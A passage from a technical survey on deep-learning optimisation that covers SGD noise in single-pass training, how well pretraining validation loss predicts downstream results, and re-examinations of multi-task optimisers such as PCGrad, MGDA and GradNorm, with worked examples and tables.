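When SGD trains on fresh data, each batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss, rather than of the loss on a fixed training set. Lowering the loss and generalising to new data from the same source therefore become the same problem. Gradient noise could still matter, because it might steer a deep network towards a better solution than noiseless gradient descent would find.

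### Noise in repeated passes and in a single pass

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested this by training the same networks both ways. The table lists the data they used.

| Network | Single-pass data | Repeated-pass data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier | ImageNet, 10 epochs with random augmentation | 128,000 ImageNet images |
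| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

The ImageNet runs only imitate a single pass, since the network sees each photograph ten times in slightly different versions.

With repeated passes over the data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but levelled off at a higher value than smaller batches did. This is the benefit of noise that Smith and colleagues found. It disappeared in a single pass, where runs with larger batches had lower loss after any given number of steps, on both images and text.

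Small batches still make better use of data. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images processed instead of the number of steps, larger batches did worse. The choice of batch size in single-pass training is therefore mostly a trade-off, since a larger batch makes each step more accurate but uses more data and computation.

They seem to have kept the learning rate η fixed when they changed the batch size B. Some of the disadvantage of small batches may come from a rate that was too high for them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But keeping η fixed separates the effect of noise from that of step size, because only the noise part of the penalty in the modified loss that SGD effectively minimises then changes with B.

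### The "golden path" and the jump in the loss

There are two possible reasons why less noise gives a lower loss in a single pass. The noisy run might take a different route to a worse solution, which Vyas and colleagues call a "fork in the road". Or it might follow the same route as noiseless gradient descent but fluctuate around it, which they call the "golden path" hypothesis.

To test whether gradient noise leads training to a different solution, researchers trained GPT-2-small on C4 with a batch size of 64 and raised it to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through training. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, shifted some steps to the right. This means that the small-batch run was on the same path but behind. If it had been heading for a different solution, reducing the noise should have made little difference.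 For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without any shift.

Vyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with a matching result. When they cut the batch size from 512 to 64 after 960 steps, the loss immediately rose and then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

A one-parameter problem shows why the drop is so quick. With loss ½θ², learning rate η = 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 8 at every step, a run settles at an average loss 0.21 above the minimum. A batch eight times as large cuts the noise variance to 1 and the excess loss to 0.026. If the batch size rises by this factor in the middle of the run, the excess loss falls from 0.21 to 0.049 within ten steps and to 0.029 within twenty. Vyas and colleagues prove that, on any convex quadratic loss with constant noise, the average of many SGD runs follows gradient descent exactly, and more noise never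 lowers the expected loss. The theorem does not explain the shift on C4, where the noisy run had also made less progress.

The derivation of the modified loss suggests a reason why the noise penalty brings no advantage with fresh data. After m steps, SGD has moved by −η times the sum of the batch gradients, plus η² times the sum of the products H_j g_k, in which batch k came before batch j. Fresh batches are independent of each other, so each product averages to Hg, where H and g are now the Hessian and gradient of the test loss. The average movement is

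−mηg + ½m(m − 1)η²Hg,

which is also where m steps of gradient descent on the test loss would lead, to the same accuracy. The noise penalty in the earlier derivation came from comparing SGD with gradient flow on a fixed training set. Measured against the test loss, it drops out in the first pass. This calculation covers only a short stretch of training and ignores how far individual runs spread apart, so it makes the experimental result plausible but does not prove it.

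Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the predictions. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3. After the batch size rose, the distance between the previously noisy model and a low-noise model with the same loss matched the distance between two low-noise models with different random starts. Without the change in batch size, the noisy model stayed further away. The result held on CIFAR-5m and C4, for several choices of when to increase the batch size.

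Noise can change which minimum training reaches, as in the two-minima example of Wu, Ma and E, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They also make no claim about the parameters themselves, since two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Their language model is tiny by current standards, so the evidence for large models is indirect.

Regularisation can help even when there is no generalisation gap. In single-pass training on CIFAR-5m, a small amount of weight decay gave a lower test loss than none. As there was no gap to close, the weight decay must have helped the network learn. Han, Bordt and colleagues similarly describe weight decay in large-scale pretraining mainly as an aid to stable optimisation.

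### What "better" means after pretraining

Training in a single pass guarantees that the training loss estimates a language model's performance on new text of the same kind, but most people want language models to do something other than predict such text.

Pretraining validation loss is the average loss on held-out text from the same sources as the training text. In single-pass training, the training loss stays close to the validation loss. Downstream performance is how well the model does on other tasks. Researchers measure it as accuracy on benchmark questions or as the loss on the correct answers, either straight after pretraining or after fine-tuning on the task. The validation loss can predict some of these measures well and others poorly.

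### Evidence that a lower loss carries over

The broadest support comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which covers models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some runs trained once on fresh text, others repeated the same text for many epochs, and others added machine-written paraphrases of it. In plots of benchmark results against validation loss, the runs fell on the single curve mentioned in the opening section. Each benchmark also gave a single curve when plotted separately.

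Those plots use two kinds of benchmark. Small models get almost every question wrong on the harder ones, such as school maths problems (GSM8K) and programming exercises (HumanEval), so the measure for these was the number of bits the model needs per byte of the correct answer. (A loss of 2.77 per token is 4 bits, so with 4 bytes per token it is 1 bit per byte.) The curve for the hard benchmarks therefore compares one kind of loss with another, and does not show that a model with lower loss can solve the problems. The curve for the five easier benchmarks is stronger evidence because it uses accuracy.

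The losses also varied widely. The fitted scaling law gives a loss after 30 billion fresh tokens of about 3.8 for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest. Such a large difference very likely affected the benchmarks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, looked at smaller differences. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the usual amount, so it reread the same text many times. With ordinary training, validation loss was lowest at epoch 16 of 100 and rose steadily afterwards. They also tried three ways of varying the text: replacing some input tokens with random ones, reversing half of the passages, and sometimes having the model predict a token further ahead than the next one. The table shows the lowest validation loss and the mean accuracy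 on five benchmarks without fine-tuning.

| Training | Validation loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.000 | 41.0% |
| Random tokens (15%) | 3.826 | 42.5% |
| Reversed text | 3.910 | 42.5% |
| Later tokens | 3.870 | 43.3% |
| Random tokens (15%) and reversed text | 3.884 | 41.2% |
| Random tokens (15%) and later tokens | 3.909 | 41.2% |
| Reversed text and later tokens | 3.824 | 42.1% |
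| Random tokens (5%), reversed text and later tokens | 3.792 | 42.9% |

All seven variants beat ordinary training on both loss and accuracy. Among the seven, lower loss goes only loosely with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that validation loss is a sound target overall, but that benchmark scores at this scale are too noisy for a fine ranking of the methods.

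Even the overall agreement is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from COPA, a test of cause and effect. Ordinary training scored 50% on COPA and the most accurate variant scored 60%, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.3 points between their mean scores. Without COPA, one of the seven variants would score slightly below ordinary training on average.

Pretraining loss is also a good guide when comparing optimisers. According to *Nexus*, switching a three-billion-parameter model from AdamW to Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised mean benchmark accuracy by 2.3 points. In a plot of downstream loss against pretraining loss, the two optimisers followed almost the same curve, so Muon's downstream advantage was about what its lower pretraining loss would predict.

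### When the lowest loss is not the best choice

Han, Bordt and colleagues varied only the weight decay during pretraining, then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks, including reasoning, common sense and safety. They trained five groups of Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models. Most groups were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently, and one on 140. The table shows which tested weight decay gave the lowest validation loss and which gave the best average result on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

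| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for validation loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is the clearest example. The model trained with a weight decay of 0.1, the usual default, had the lowest pretraining validation loss, at 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 for 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0. After fine-tuning, though, it did noticeably worse than both of the others.

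Within each group, models with lower validation loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, although each group had at most ten models, so the correlations are only suggestive. The advantage of higher weight decay persisted when the pretraining learning rate or the fine-tuning settings changed.

Han, Bordt and colleagues suggest that weight decay makes a model easier to adapt. They trained linear classifiers to recognise a text's topic or sentiment from the models' internal representations, and these classifiers were more accurate for models trained with higher weight decay. Those models also memorised less of their training text, as measured by the gap between training and validation loss. These correlations do not establish which change, if any, causes the better fine-tuning.

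*Nexus* reports a different exception, in which the pretraining losses are nearly equal. It treats text as coming from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, each with its own best parameter values. Two solutions can have the same average loss even if the sources' minima are close together for one and far apart for the other.

Suppose there are K sources, each with a loss of curvature h, and their minima have variance σ². *Nexus* proves that the expected loss on a new source, drawn from the same distribution, is higher than the training loss by hσ²/K. This is Takeuchi's estimate, C/(hK), with sources in place of examples, because the sources' gradients at a common point have variance C = h²σ². A single pass provides new examples but no new sources, so it can remove the gap between training and test text while leaving a gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

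The *Nexus* algorithm is meant to bring the minima together by making gradients from different batches point in more similar directions. Large models are usually trained by adding up gradients from several small batches, all computed at the same parameters, before taking one step. *Nexus* instead moves a temporary copy of the model a little after each small batch, then passes the copy's total movement to AdamW as if it were the gradient. Each later gradient is therefore computed at a slightly shifted point, which on average pushes the gradients towards greater similarity. The inner learning rate sets the size of the temporary steps and so the strength of this push. The method needs almost no extra computation. The table shows the results for the three-billion-parameter model.

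| Optimiser | Inner learning rate | Pretraining validation loss | Mean benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | None | 1.606 | 37.1% |
| AdamW with Nexus | 0.01 | 1.598 | 38.2% |
| AdamW with Nexus | 0.04 | 1.600 | 39.5% |
| AdamW with Nexus | 0.10 | 1.602 | 40.2% |
| AdamW with Nexus | 0.40 | 1.622 | 37.7% |

Between 0.01 and 0.10, the loss gets slightly worse while accuracy rises by two points. At 0.40 the loss is clearly worse, and most of the gain in accuracy disappears.

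The most striking result, a rise in GSM8K accuracy from 44% with AdamW to 59% with Nexus, depended on the learning-rate schedule. Under a different schedule, AdamW scored 60% and Nexus 59%. The average over all benchmarks is more reliable, and it was 2.4 points higher with Nexus under that second schedule. Under both schedules, the loss on the correct benchmark answers was also about 0.03 lower with Nexus, while the pretraining losses differed by at most 0.004. Gains in mean accuracy grew with model size, from 0.8 points at 130 million parameters to 3.2 at 2.3 billion (not counting embeddings).

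There is less evidence for the explanation than for the result. The distance from the trained model to the nearest minimum for each downstream task fell by less than 3% on all but one task, where it rose slightly. The similarity between the pretraining gradient and the task gradient fell on GSM8K, even though that benchmark had the largest gain.

In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from a lower loss. They trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, a language model that reads text by updating an internal state instead of using attention, on 50 billion tokens. Using Muon for one group of weights gave a validation loss of 2.8853, compared with 2.9027 for AdamW alone. Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks without fine-tuning was 42.0% with Muon and 41.7% with AdamW alone. Muon scored higher on four of the seven, but AdamW was ahead by 2.1 points on LAMBADA,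 which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Each result comes from a single run.

### Why the studies disagree

The small loss difference explains the Mamba result. Chen and colleagues found that a difference of 0.05 in validation loss corresponded to only one or two points of mean accuracy in a model of similar size. At that rate, a difference of 0.017 should correspond to 0.3 to 0.7 points. Battalov and colleagues found a difference of 0.3 points, and their reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.7 points in the comparison. The experiment was too small to detect the expected gain, so it is weak evidence against using loss as a guide to accuracy.

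The same drop in loss can matter more in a model whose loss is already lower. In scaling laws, loss approaches a floor that more data or computation cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. If the floor were 1.35, as in the fit from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, a drop of 0.03 would remove 1% of the loss above the floor for a model at 4.35 but 10% for a model at 1.65. This may be why Muon's 0.029 reduction in loss came with a 2.3-point gain in the larger *Nexus* model, although the benchmarks also differed.

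Size cannot explain the weight-decay result, where a model with a loss almost 0.1 higher did better after fine-tuning. The relevant differences are what varied between the runs and when the researchers tested the models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the runs differed mainly in model size and in the amount and kind of text, and the weight decay was whatever gave the lowest validation loss. Those runs therefore cannot show how weight decay affects later tasks at a given loss. The researchers also ran the benchmarks straight after pretraining, which measured what the model already knew, whereas Han, Bordt and colleagues measured how well a model could learn something new.

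A study of chemistry models makes the same distinction within one experiment. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols, then tested them on 36 tasks such as predicting chemical properties. Held-out pretraining loss fell whenever they increased the model size, the amount of data or the length of training. The effect on the tasks depended on which one they increased:

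- Larger models usually did better, so lower loss was a fairly good guide.
- More data helped up to 2.7 billion tokens. Beyond that, the gains shrank and some results got worse.
- Longer training did little for fine-tuned models after an early point. When Sagawa and Kojima froze the model and trained only a linear layer on top, results tended to get worse, and for 26 of the 36 tasks lower pretraining loss went with worse performance.

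In the experiment on training length, results on the tasks peaked before the end of the first pass, so repeated data cannot explain the later decline. The model had 4.87 million parameters and 42.4 billion tokens of data, or about 8,700 tokens per parameter, which is far more than language models normally get. The model may have run out of useful things to learn from the strings. Sagawa and Kojima also tested whether the trace of the Hessian could predict results on the tasks, since earlier work on ordinary language models had found it useful. The trace fell along with the pretraining loss and was no more reliable a predictor.

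Validation loss is therefore a good guide for choosing between runs that differ greatly in size or data. When similar runs have losses within a few hundredths of each other, the one with the lowest loss can easily be the wrong choice, especially if the runs differ in regularisation or the model will be fine-tuned. Testing each candidate on a small sample of the intended tasks, as Sagawa and Kojima recommend, is safer.

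### How OpenAI used loss in pretraining GPT-4.5

*OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a write-up by the software vendor Weights & Biases, reports that the GPT-4.5 team treated loss and perplexity as more important than task benchmarks because it reasoned that a model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in the text. The write-up adds that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model can do. It gives no figures for this, but a floor on the loss would have that effect.

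## Multi-task optimisers that aim for lower training loss

In multi-task learning, a network has one loss per task, and training it on their sum sometimes gives worse results than training a separate network for each task. A popular explanation is that the tasks interfere with each other and keep the summed training loss too high, so researchers have designed many optimisers to lower it. These optimisers are another test of whether lower training loss leads to better performance on new data.

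### The summed loss and its units

Most multi-task networks have a shared encoder followed by a small separate part, called a head, for each task. Given a street photograph, one head might label every pixel as road, car or pedestrian, while another estimates how far away each pixel is. With K tasks, training minimises

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ),

where L_k is the training loss of task k and w_k is its weight. In the plain sum, every weight is 1. Each head affects only its own task's loss, so the tasks interfere only through the encoder.

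Task losses are often on different scales. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies a squared loss by 10,000 without making the task any harder. In *GradNorm*, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on two similar regression tasks, one with outputs 100 times as large as the other's. When the two losses were weighted equally, the large-scale task kept the network from learning the other one.

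The sum of the losses is also a poor way to compare such networks. Suppose the two losses start at 1 and 10,000. A network that halves the second loss and learns nothing about the first task ends with a sum of 5,001. A network that learns the first task perfectly and cuts the second loss by 49% ends with a higher sum, 5,100, although most people would prefer it. Chen and colleagues therefore divided each task's test loss by its starting value before adding.

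### Excess risk

Dividing by the starting loss does not correct for some tasks having noisier labels than others. In the averaging problems from the opening section, the lowest possible loss is 0.33 when estimating the average of 1, 2 and 3, and 33.3 when estimating the average of −8, 2 and 12. If θ is 3 instead of the best value, 2, the losses are 0.83 and 33.8. Training can lower each by only 0.5, but an optimiser that gives more weight to tasks with high losses would put nearly all the weight on the second.

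*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead weights tasks by excess risk, which is a task's loss minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on it. That lowest loss is unknown in practice, so the method estimates excess risk from the gradient and curvature. Near a minimum, a task with gradient g and Hessian H is about ½gᵀH⁻¹g above its lowest loss. In the example, g and H are both 1 for both tasks, so the method correctly estimates an excess risk of 0.5 for each.

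Their algorithm, ExcessMTL, repeats these steps:

1. **Estimate the excess risk.** The Hessian is too large to compute, so the algorithm replaces it with the square root of the running sum of each parameter's squared gradients.
2. **Adjust for scale.** It divides each estimate by its value at the start of training.
3. **Update the weights.** It multiplies each task's weight by the exponential of its excess risk times a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
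4. **Train.** It takes an ordinary step on the weighted sum.

The replacement in step 1 is crude. If a task's gradient kept the same size g at every step, the estimate after t steps would be g/√t, so it would fall tenfold between step 100 and step 10,000 even if the task made no progress. On a small test problem, the estimates still followed the measured excess risk closely, up to a constant factor.

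He et al. then replaced some of one task's training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on the other tasks. On MultiMNIST, where a network reads two overlapping handwritten digits, ExcessMTL's accuracy on the clean digit stayed flat as the noise increased. The other four adaptive methods lost accuracy on that digit because they gave too much weight to the noisy one. The plain sum did nearly as well as ExcessMTL. On Office-Home, which has 15,500 images of objects in four styles, ExcessMTL did best and the plain sum did worse than most adaptive methods. The comparison did not include fixed unequal weights.

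### How PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm work

The usual argument for specialised optimisers is that task gradients can conflict. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two task gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They accept that conflict alone does no harm, because the summed gradient still gives a descent direction for the summed loss. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved along the step. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less, and hurt the other task more, than the slopes suggest.

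Take two tasks with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is −0.5, so they conflict. The plain sum is (0.5, 1). Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately.
2. If the inner product of two gradients is negative, subtract from each the part that points against the other. Here g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), and g₂ becomes (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1).
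3. With more than two tasks, repeat this for every other task in random order.
4. Add up the results, which gives (0.8, 1.4).

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) comes from research on optimising several objectives at once. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks:

1. Compute each task's gradient.
2. Find the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. With two tasks, the weight on g₁ is (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², limited to between 0 and 1. Here it is 1.75/3.25 = 0.54.
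3. Step along that average, which is 0.54 × (1, 0) + 0.46 × (−0.5, 1), or about (0.31, 0.46). If it isn't zero, a small enough step lowers every task's loss.
4. If it is zero, stop. No direction then lowers all the losses at once, to first order.

Calculating a gradient for every task takes a lot of compute, so Sener and Koltun also give a version that uses gradients with respect to the encoder's output and needs only one backward pass through the encoder.

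GradNorm leaves the directions alone and adjusts the weights so that the tasks learn at similar speeds:

1. Measure the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually in the last shared layer. With weights of 1, the lengths here are 1 and 1.12, and the average is 1.06.
2. Divide each task's current loss by its starting loss, then by the average of these ratios. If the losses have fallen to 40% and 80% of their starting values, the results are 0.67 and 1.33.
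3. Set a target length for each gradient: the average length times this number to the power α. With α = 1.5, the targets are 0.58 and 1.63.
4. Move the weights a little towards the values that would meet the targets, here about 0.58 and 1.46, and rescale them to add up to the number of tasks.

With weights of 0.58 and 1.46, the update would be about (−0.15, 1.46), which slightly raises the first task's loss. This can happen because GradNorm gives more weight to tasks that are behind, as the second task is here. The same rule causes trouble with noisy labels, since a noisy task's loss falls slowly however well the network has learnt it.

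The table compares the plain sum, PCGrad and MGDA on these gradients, and again with the first gradient ten times as long. The last two columns show how much each task's loss falls per unit of learning rate for a very small step.

| g₁ | Method | Update | Fall in task 1 loss | Fall in task 2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1 |
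| (1, 0) | MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| (10, 0) | Plain sum | (9.5, 1) | 95 | −3.75 |
| (10, 0) | PCGrad | (8, 5) | 80 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | MGDA | (0.09, 0.94) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the three updates point within about 7 degrees of each other. PCGrad's update is 44% longer than the plain sum and MGDA's is half as long, so changing the learning rate would reproduce most of the difference. In the second case, the methods differ by more than step size, because the plain step makes task 2 worse.

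Yu and colleagues prove that a PCGrad step can lead to a lower summed loss than a plain gradient step when the gradients conflict strongly enough relative to their difference in length, the curvature is high and the learning rate is large. The learning rate must be at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, and at that rate the plain step doesn't lower the loss. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with plain training at a learning rate that is too high for the plain step, a problem that lowering the rate would also fix.

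### Re-examinations of the plain sum

The original papers reported clear improvements. PCGrad solved all ten tasks in a simulated robot-arm benchmark called Meta-World, while ordinary joint training failed to learn half of them. On a small set of indoor photographs, GradNorm had lower test error on all three tasks than training on the plain sum of the task losses. But fixed weights derived from GradNorm did about as well as GradNorm, an early sign that adjusting the weights during training might not matter much.

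Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, suspected that the earlier baselines lacked regularisation. They ran the plain sum of task losses and the specialised optimisers with the same code, tuned weight decay separately for each method, and added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They chose models by validation accuracy and reported test results. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of faces and 40 yes-or-no attributes, each treated as a task. Cityscapes has street scenes and two tasks, pixel labelling and depth estimation. IMTL looks for an update that treats all task gradients equally, and GradDrop randomly drops gradient entries whose signs disagree between tasks. The last row shows a method that uses random task weights at every step.

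| Method | MultiMNIST accuracy | CelebA accuracy | CelebA time per epoch | Cityscapes pixel accuracy | Cityscapes depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 94.8% | 90.9% | 287 s | 92.0% | 0.0130 |
| PCGrad | 94.8% | 90.9% | 10,150 s | 92.0% | 0.0129 |
| MGDA | 94.8% | 90.2% | about 700 s | 91.9% | 0.0142 |
| IMTL | 94.9% | 90.9% | 361 s | 91.6% | 0.0128 |
| GradDrop | 93.5% | 91.0% | 300 s | 91.9% | 0.0129 |
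| Random weights | 94.3% | 91.0% | 305 s | 92.0% | 0.0131 |

No method consistently beat the plain sum of the task losses, and random weights did about as well as calculated ones. On Meta-World, the plain sum matched PCGrad after Kurin and colleagues stabilised training with standard techniques from single-task learning, such as a larger store of past experience. Training on 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

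In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the task weights instead of leaving them equal. For each language pair, they trained 54 models to translate from English into both languages, combining nine ways of dividing the training examples between the languages with six learning rates. This gave a trade-off curve showing the lowest loss on one language for each level of loss on the other. They tuned five specialised methods, including PCGrad, MGDA and GradNorm, over the same learning rates.

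For French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method fell on the same curve as those of fixed weights. In most runs, the task weights these methods chose barely changed during training. Computing separate task gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained on the plain sum of the task losses, ran at a similar speed to the specialised methods and had lower loss on both languages.

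The results for Romanian and French, which had 610,000 and 41 million training examples respectively, are more relevant to training loss. The two languages' training losses traded off against each other as before, and each specialised method reached a point on the curve. Test loss showed no trade-off, as fixed weights of about 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French were best for both languages. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse. At equal weights, the model trains on each Romanian example about 330 times and each French one about 5 times, so it overfits the Romanian data. The training losses did not show that any point on the curve was better than the rest.

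Xin and colleagues also found large disagreements in the published results. On CelebA, Sener and Koltun reported an average error of 9.62% for the plain sum and 8.25% for MGDA, while another group reported 8.71% and 10.82%, reversing the order. Xin and colleagues got 9.23% and 9.53% respectively on the test set. Their plain sum had an error of 8.73% on the validation set, so reporting validation results makes a method look half a point better, which is more than the 0.3-point gap between the two methods.

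The two re-examinations disagree about how well equal weights work. On Cityscapes, where the segmentation loss is about ten times the depth loss, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave segmentation less than 0.2 of the total weight. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive, but they allowed each metric to use a different epoch of the same run. They did this for every method, but it can hide a trade-off between metrics that would appear in a single finished model.

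### Specialised optimisers as regularisers

If these optimisers sometimes help, lower training loss may not be the reason. Kurin and colleagues point out that several of them can stop while the summed loss could still fall. Suppose two tasks' gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). Their sum is (0.9, 0), so ordinary training continues, but PCGrad and MGDA both give an update of zero because the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

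Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad amounts to multiplying each task's gradient by a changing factor. In the worked example, its update is 1.5 × g₁ + 1.4 × g₂. They also prove that the factor is partly random with three or more tasks, where PCGrad's random order adds further noise.

Kurin and colleagues tested this on CelebA by removing dropout and weight decay. The plain sum of the task losses overfitted first, and the specialised methods delayed overfitting in much the same way as adding weight decay to the plain sum. With the plain sum, training loss fell quickly towards the minimum, while MGDA and IMTL finished with higher training loss. When they stopped each run at its best validation epoch, the plain sum was about as accurate as the others. They also changed GradDrop to drop gradient entries regardless of sign, and it worked just as well, so its benefit probably doesn't come from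 removing conflicts between task gradients.

This is good evidence that high training loss was not the main obstacle on CelebA. Kurin and colleagues present regularisation as only a partial explanation, and the Romanian result is a reason for caution about this explanation. A regulariser should help most when overfitting is the main problem, as it was there, but the specialised methods did worse than well-chosen fixed weights.

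### Where a specialised method still wins

Gama and Grassi (2025) defend specialised optimisers in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, arguing that the re-examinations used problems that were too easy. They compared the plain sum with 15 alternatives, tuning the learning rate for each method and usually regularisation too. When the two tasks were similar, such as reading two digits, the methods tied. The table shows the average change in performance on harder problems, compared with training a separate network for each task. Negative numbers mean that joint training made performance worse.

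| Problem | Tasks | Plain sum | Fixed weights from a specialised run | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, reconstruct the other | 2 | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Cityscapes, 19 classes plus depth and separating individual objects | 3 | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| QM9, properties of small molecules | 11 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The specialised methods clearly beat the plain sum here, mostly by balancing the tasks better. On the digit problem, the plain sum was 1% worse than separate training at classification and 17% worse at reconstruction. PCGrad, which only removes conflicts, scored −8.2%, hardly better than the plain sum. CAGrad, which lowers the average loss while protecting the task that is improving least, did best.

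Gama and Grassi attribute the differences to interference, which they measure by the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on the two-task problems where the methods tied, 0.45 on the harder Cityscapes problems and 0.3 on QM9. But this measure falls as the number of tasks rises, even without conflict. For K gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, it is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for eleven. The measured values therefore don't show that the QM9 gradients conflict more than the others. An average cosine below 1/√K, as on Cityscapes, can come from unequal gradient lengths as well as conflict.

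Fixed weights copied from a specialised run almost matched the best method on all three problems, which supports Xin and colleagues' claim. But those weights have to be found first, and trying just three values for each of ten free weights on QM9 would take 59,049 runs. Copied weights were also less reliable, with results ranging from about −50% to −95% when the weights came from one QM9 run. FAMO, which adjusts the weights using only the loss values and takes about as much computation as the plain sum, scored −56.9% on QM9, so separate task gradients may not be necessary either.

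Specialised multi-task optimisers are most useful when there are many tasks, their losses are on very different scales and searching over task weights would take too much compute. Excess-risk weighting can also help when some tasks have much noisier labels than others. With a few similar tasks, or when the weights can be tuned, the extra computation is hard to justify.

*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) proposes MOSEL, a newer method meant to avoid choosing the task weights before training. It draws new random weights for each batch and feeds them to the later layers of the network as an extra input. One trained network then offers a range of trade-offs, and the user picks one afterwards. The paper reports that MOSEL beats both ordinary training and specialised optimisers on multi-task problems, with about as much computation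 as an ordinary run. PCGrad and MGDA also beat their baselines at first, so MOSEL needs to be compared with fixed weights tuned as thoroughly as Xin and colleagues tuned theirs.

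## What training losses and curvature reveal about transfer between tasks

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) found that two networks with the same training loss on a task often perform differently on new data for that task. This conflicts with the assumption behind specialised multi-task optimisers that joint training hurts a task by leaving its training loss too high. They also tried to predict which tasks gain from joint training, using sharpness, gradient noise and the Fisher matrix, but none of these worked.

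### Test performance at equal training loss

Most of the experiments used five sets of tasks:

- FashionMTL uses small pictures of clothing. The target task is to classify 25,000 of them. The second task is either to classify another 25,000 with correct labels, which should help, or to fit the same 25,000 with shuffled labels, which should hurt.
- CIFAR-100 gives 20 tasks, each with five classes and about 2,500 training images. One task is to tell kinds of fish apart.
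- CelebA (faces) and Cityscapes (street scenes) are the sets from the previous section.
- GLUE is a collection of eight language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Mueller and colleagues trained each task alone and jointly with the others, using the same optimiser, the same number of steps and three random seeds. After every epoch they measured each task's loss over its training set and its test performance, and plotted one against the other. If training loss determined test performance, the single-task and multi-task curves would coincide.

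For tasks that gained or lost a lot from joint training, the curves separated within a few epochs and usually stayed apart. In FashionMTL, the network trained with extra clothing images performed better than the single-task network at the same loss, and the one trained with shuffled labels performed worse. Both differences were visible when the loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and in some other settings similar differences appeared at a million times the final value.

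The factor of a million arises partly because a classifier's loss keeps falling as its predictions become more confident, even after it gets every training example right. The more important finding is that the gap appears before either network has come close to minimising its loss.

Multi-task runs also generally finished with a higher training loss than single-task runs. So for the tasks that gained from multi-task training, choosing by lower training loss would usually have selected the worse network.

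### The early rise in the Fisher trace

Mueller and colleagues compared three properties that other researchers had used to explain performance gaps at equal training loss. Earlier sections covered two of them, sharpness and the trace of the gradient covariance, tr(C). The third is the trace of the Fisher matrix, Tr(F), early in training.

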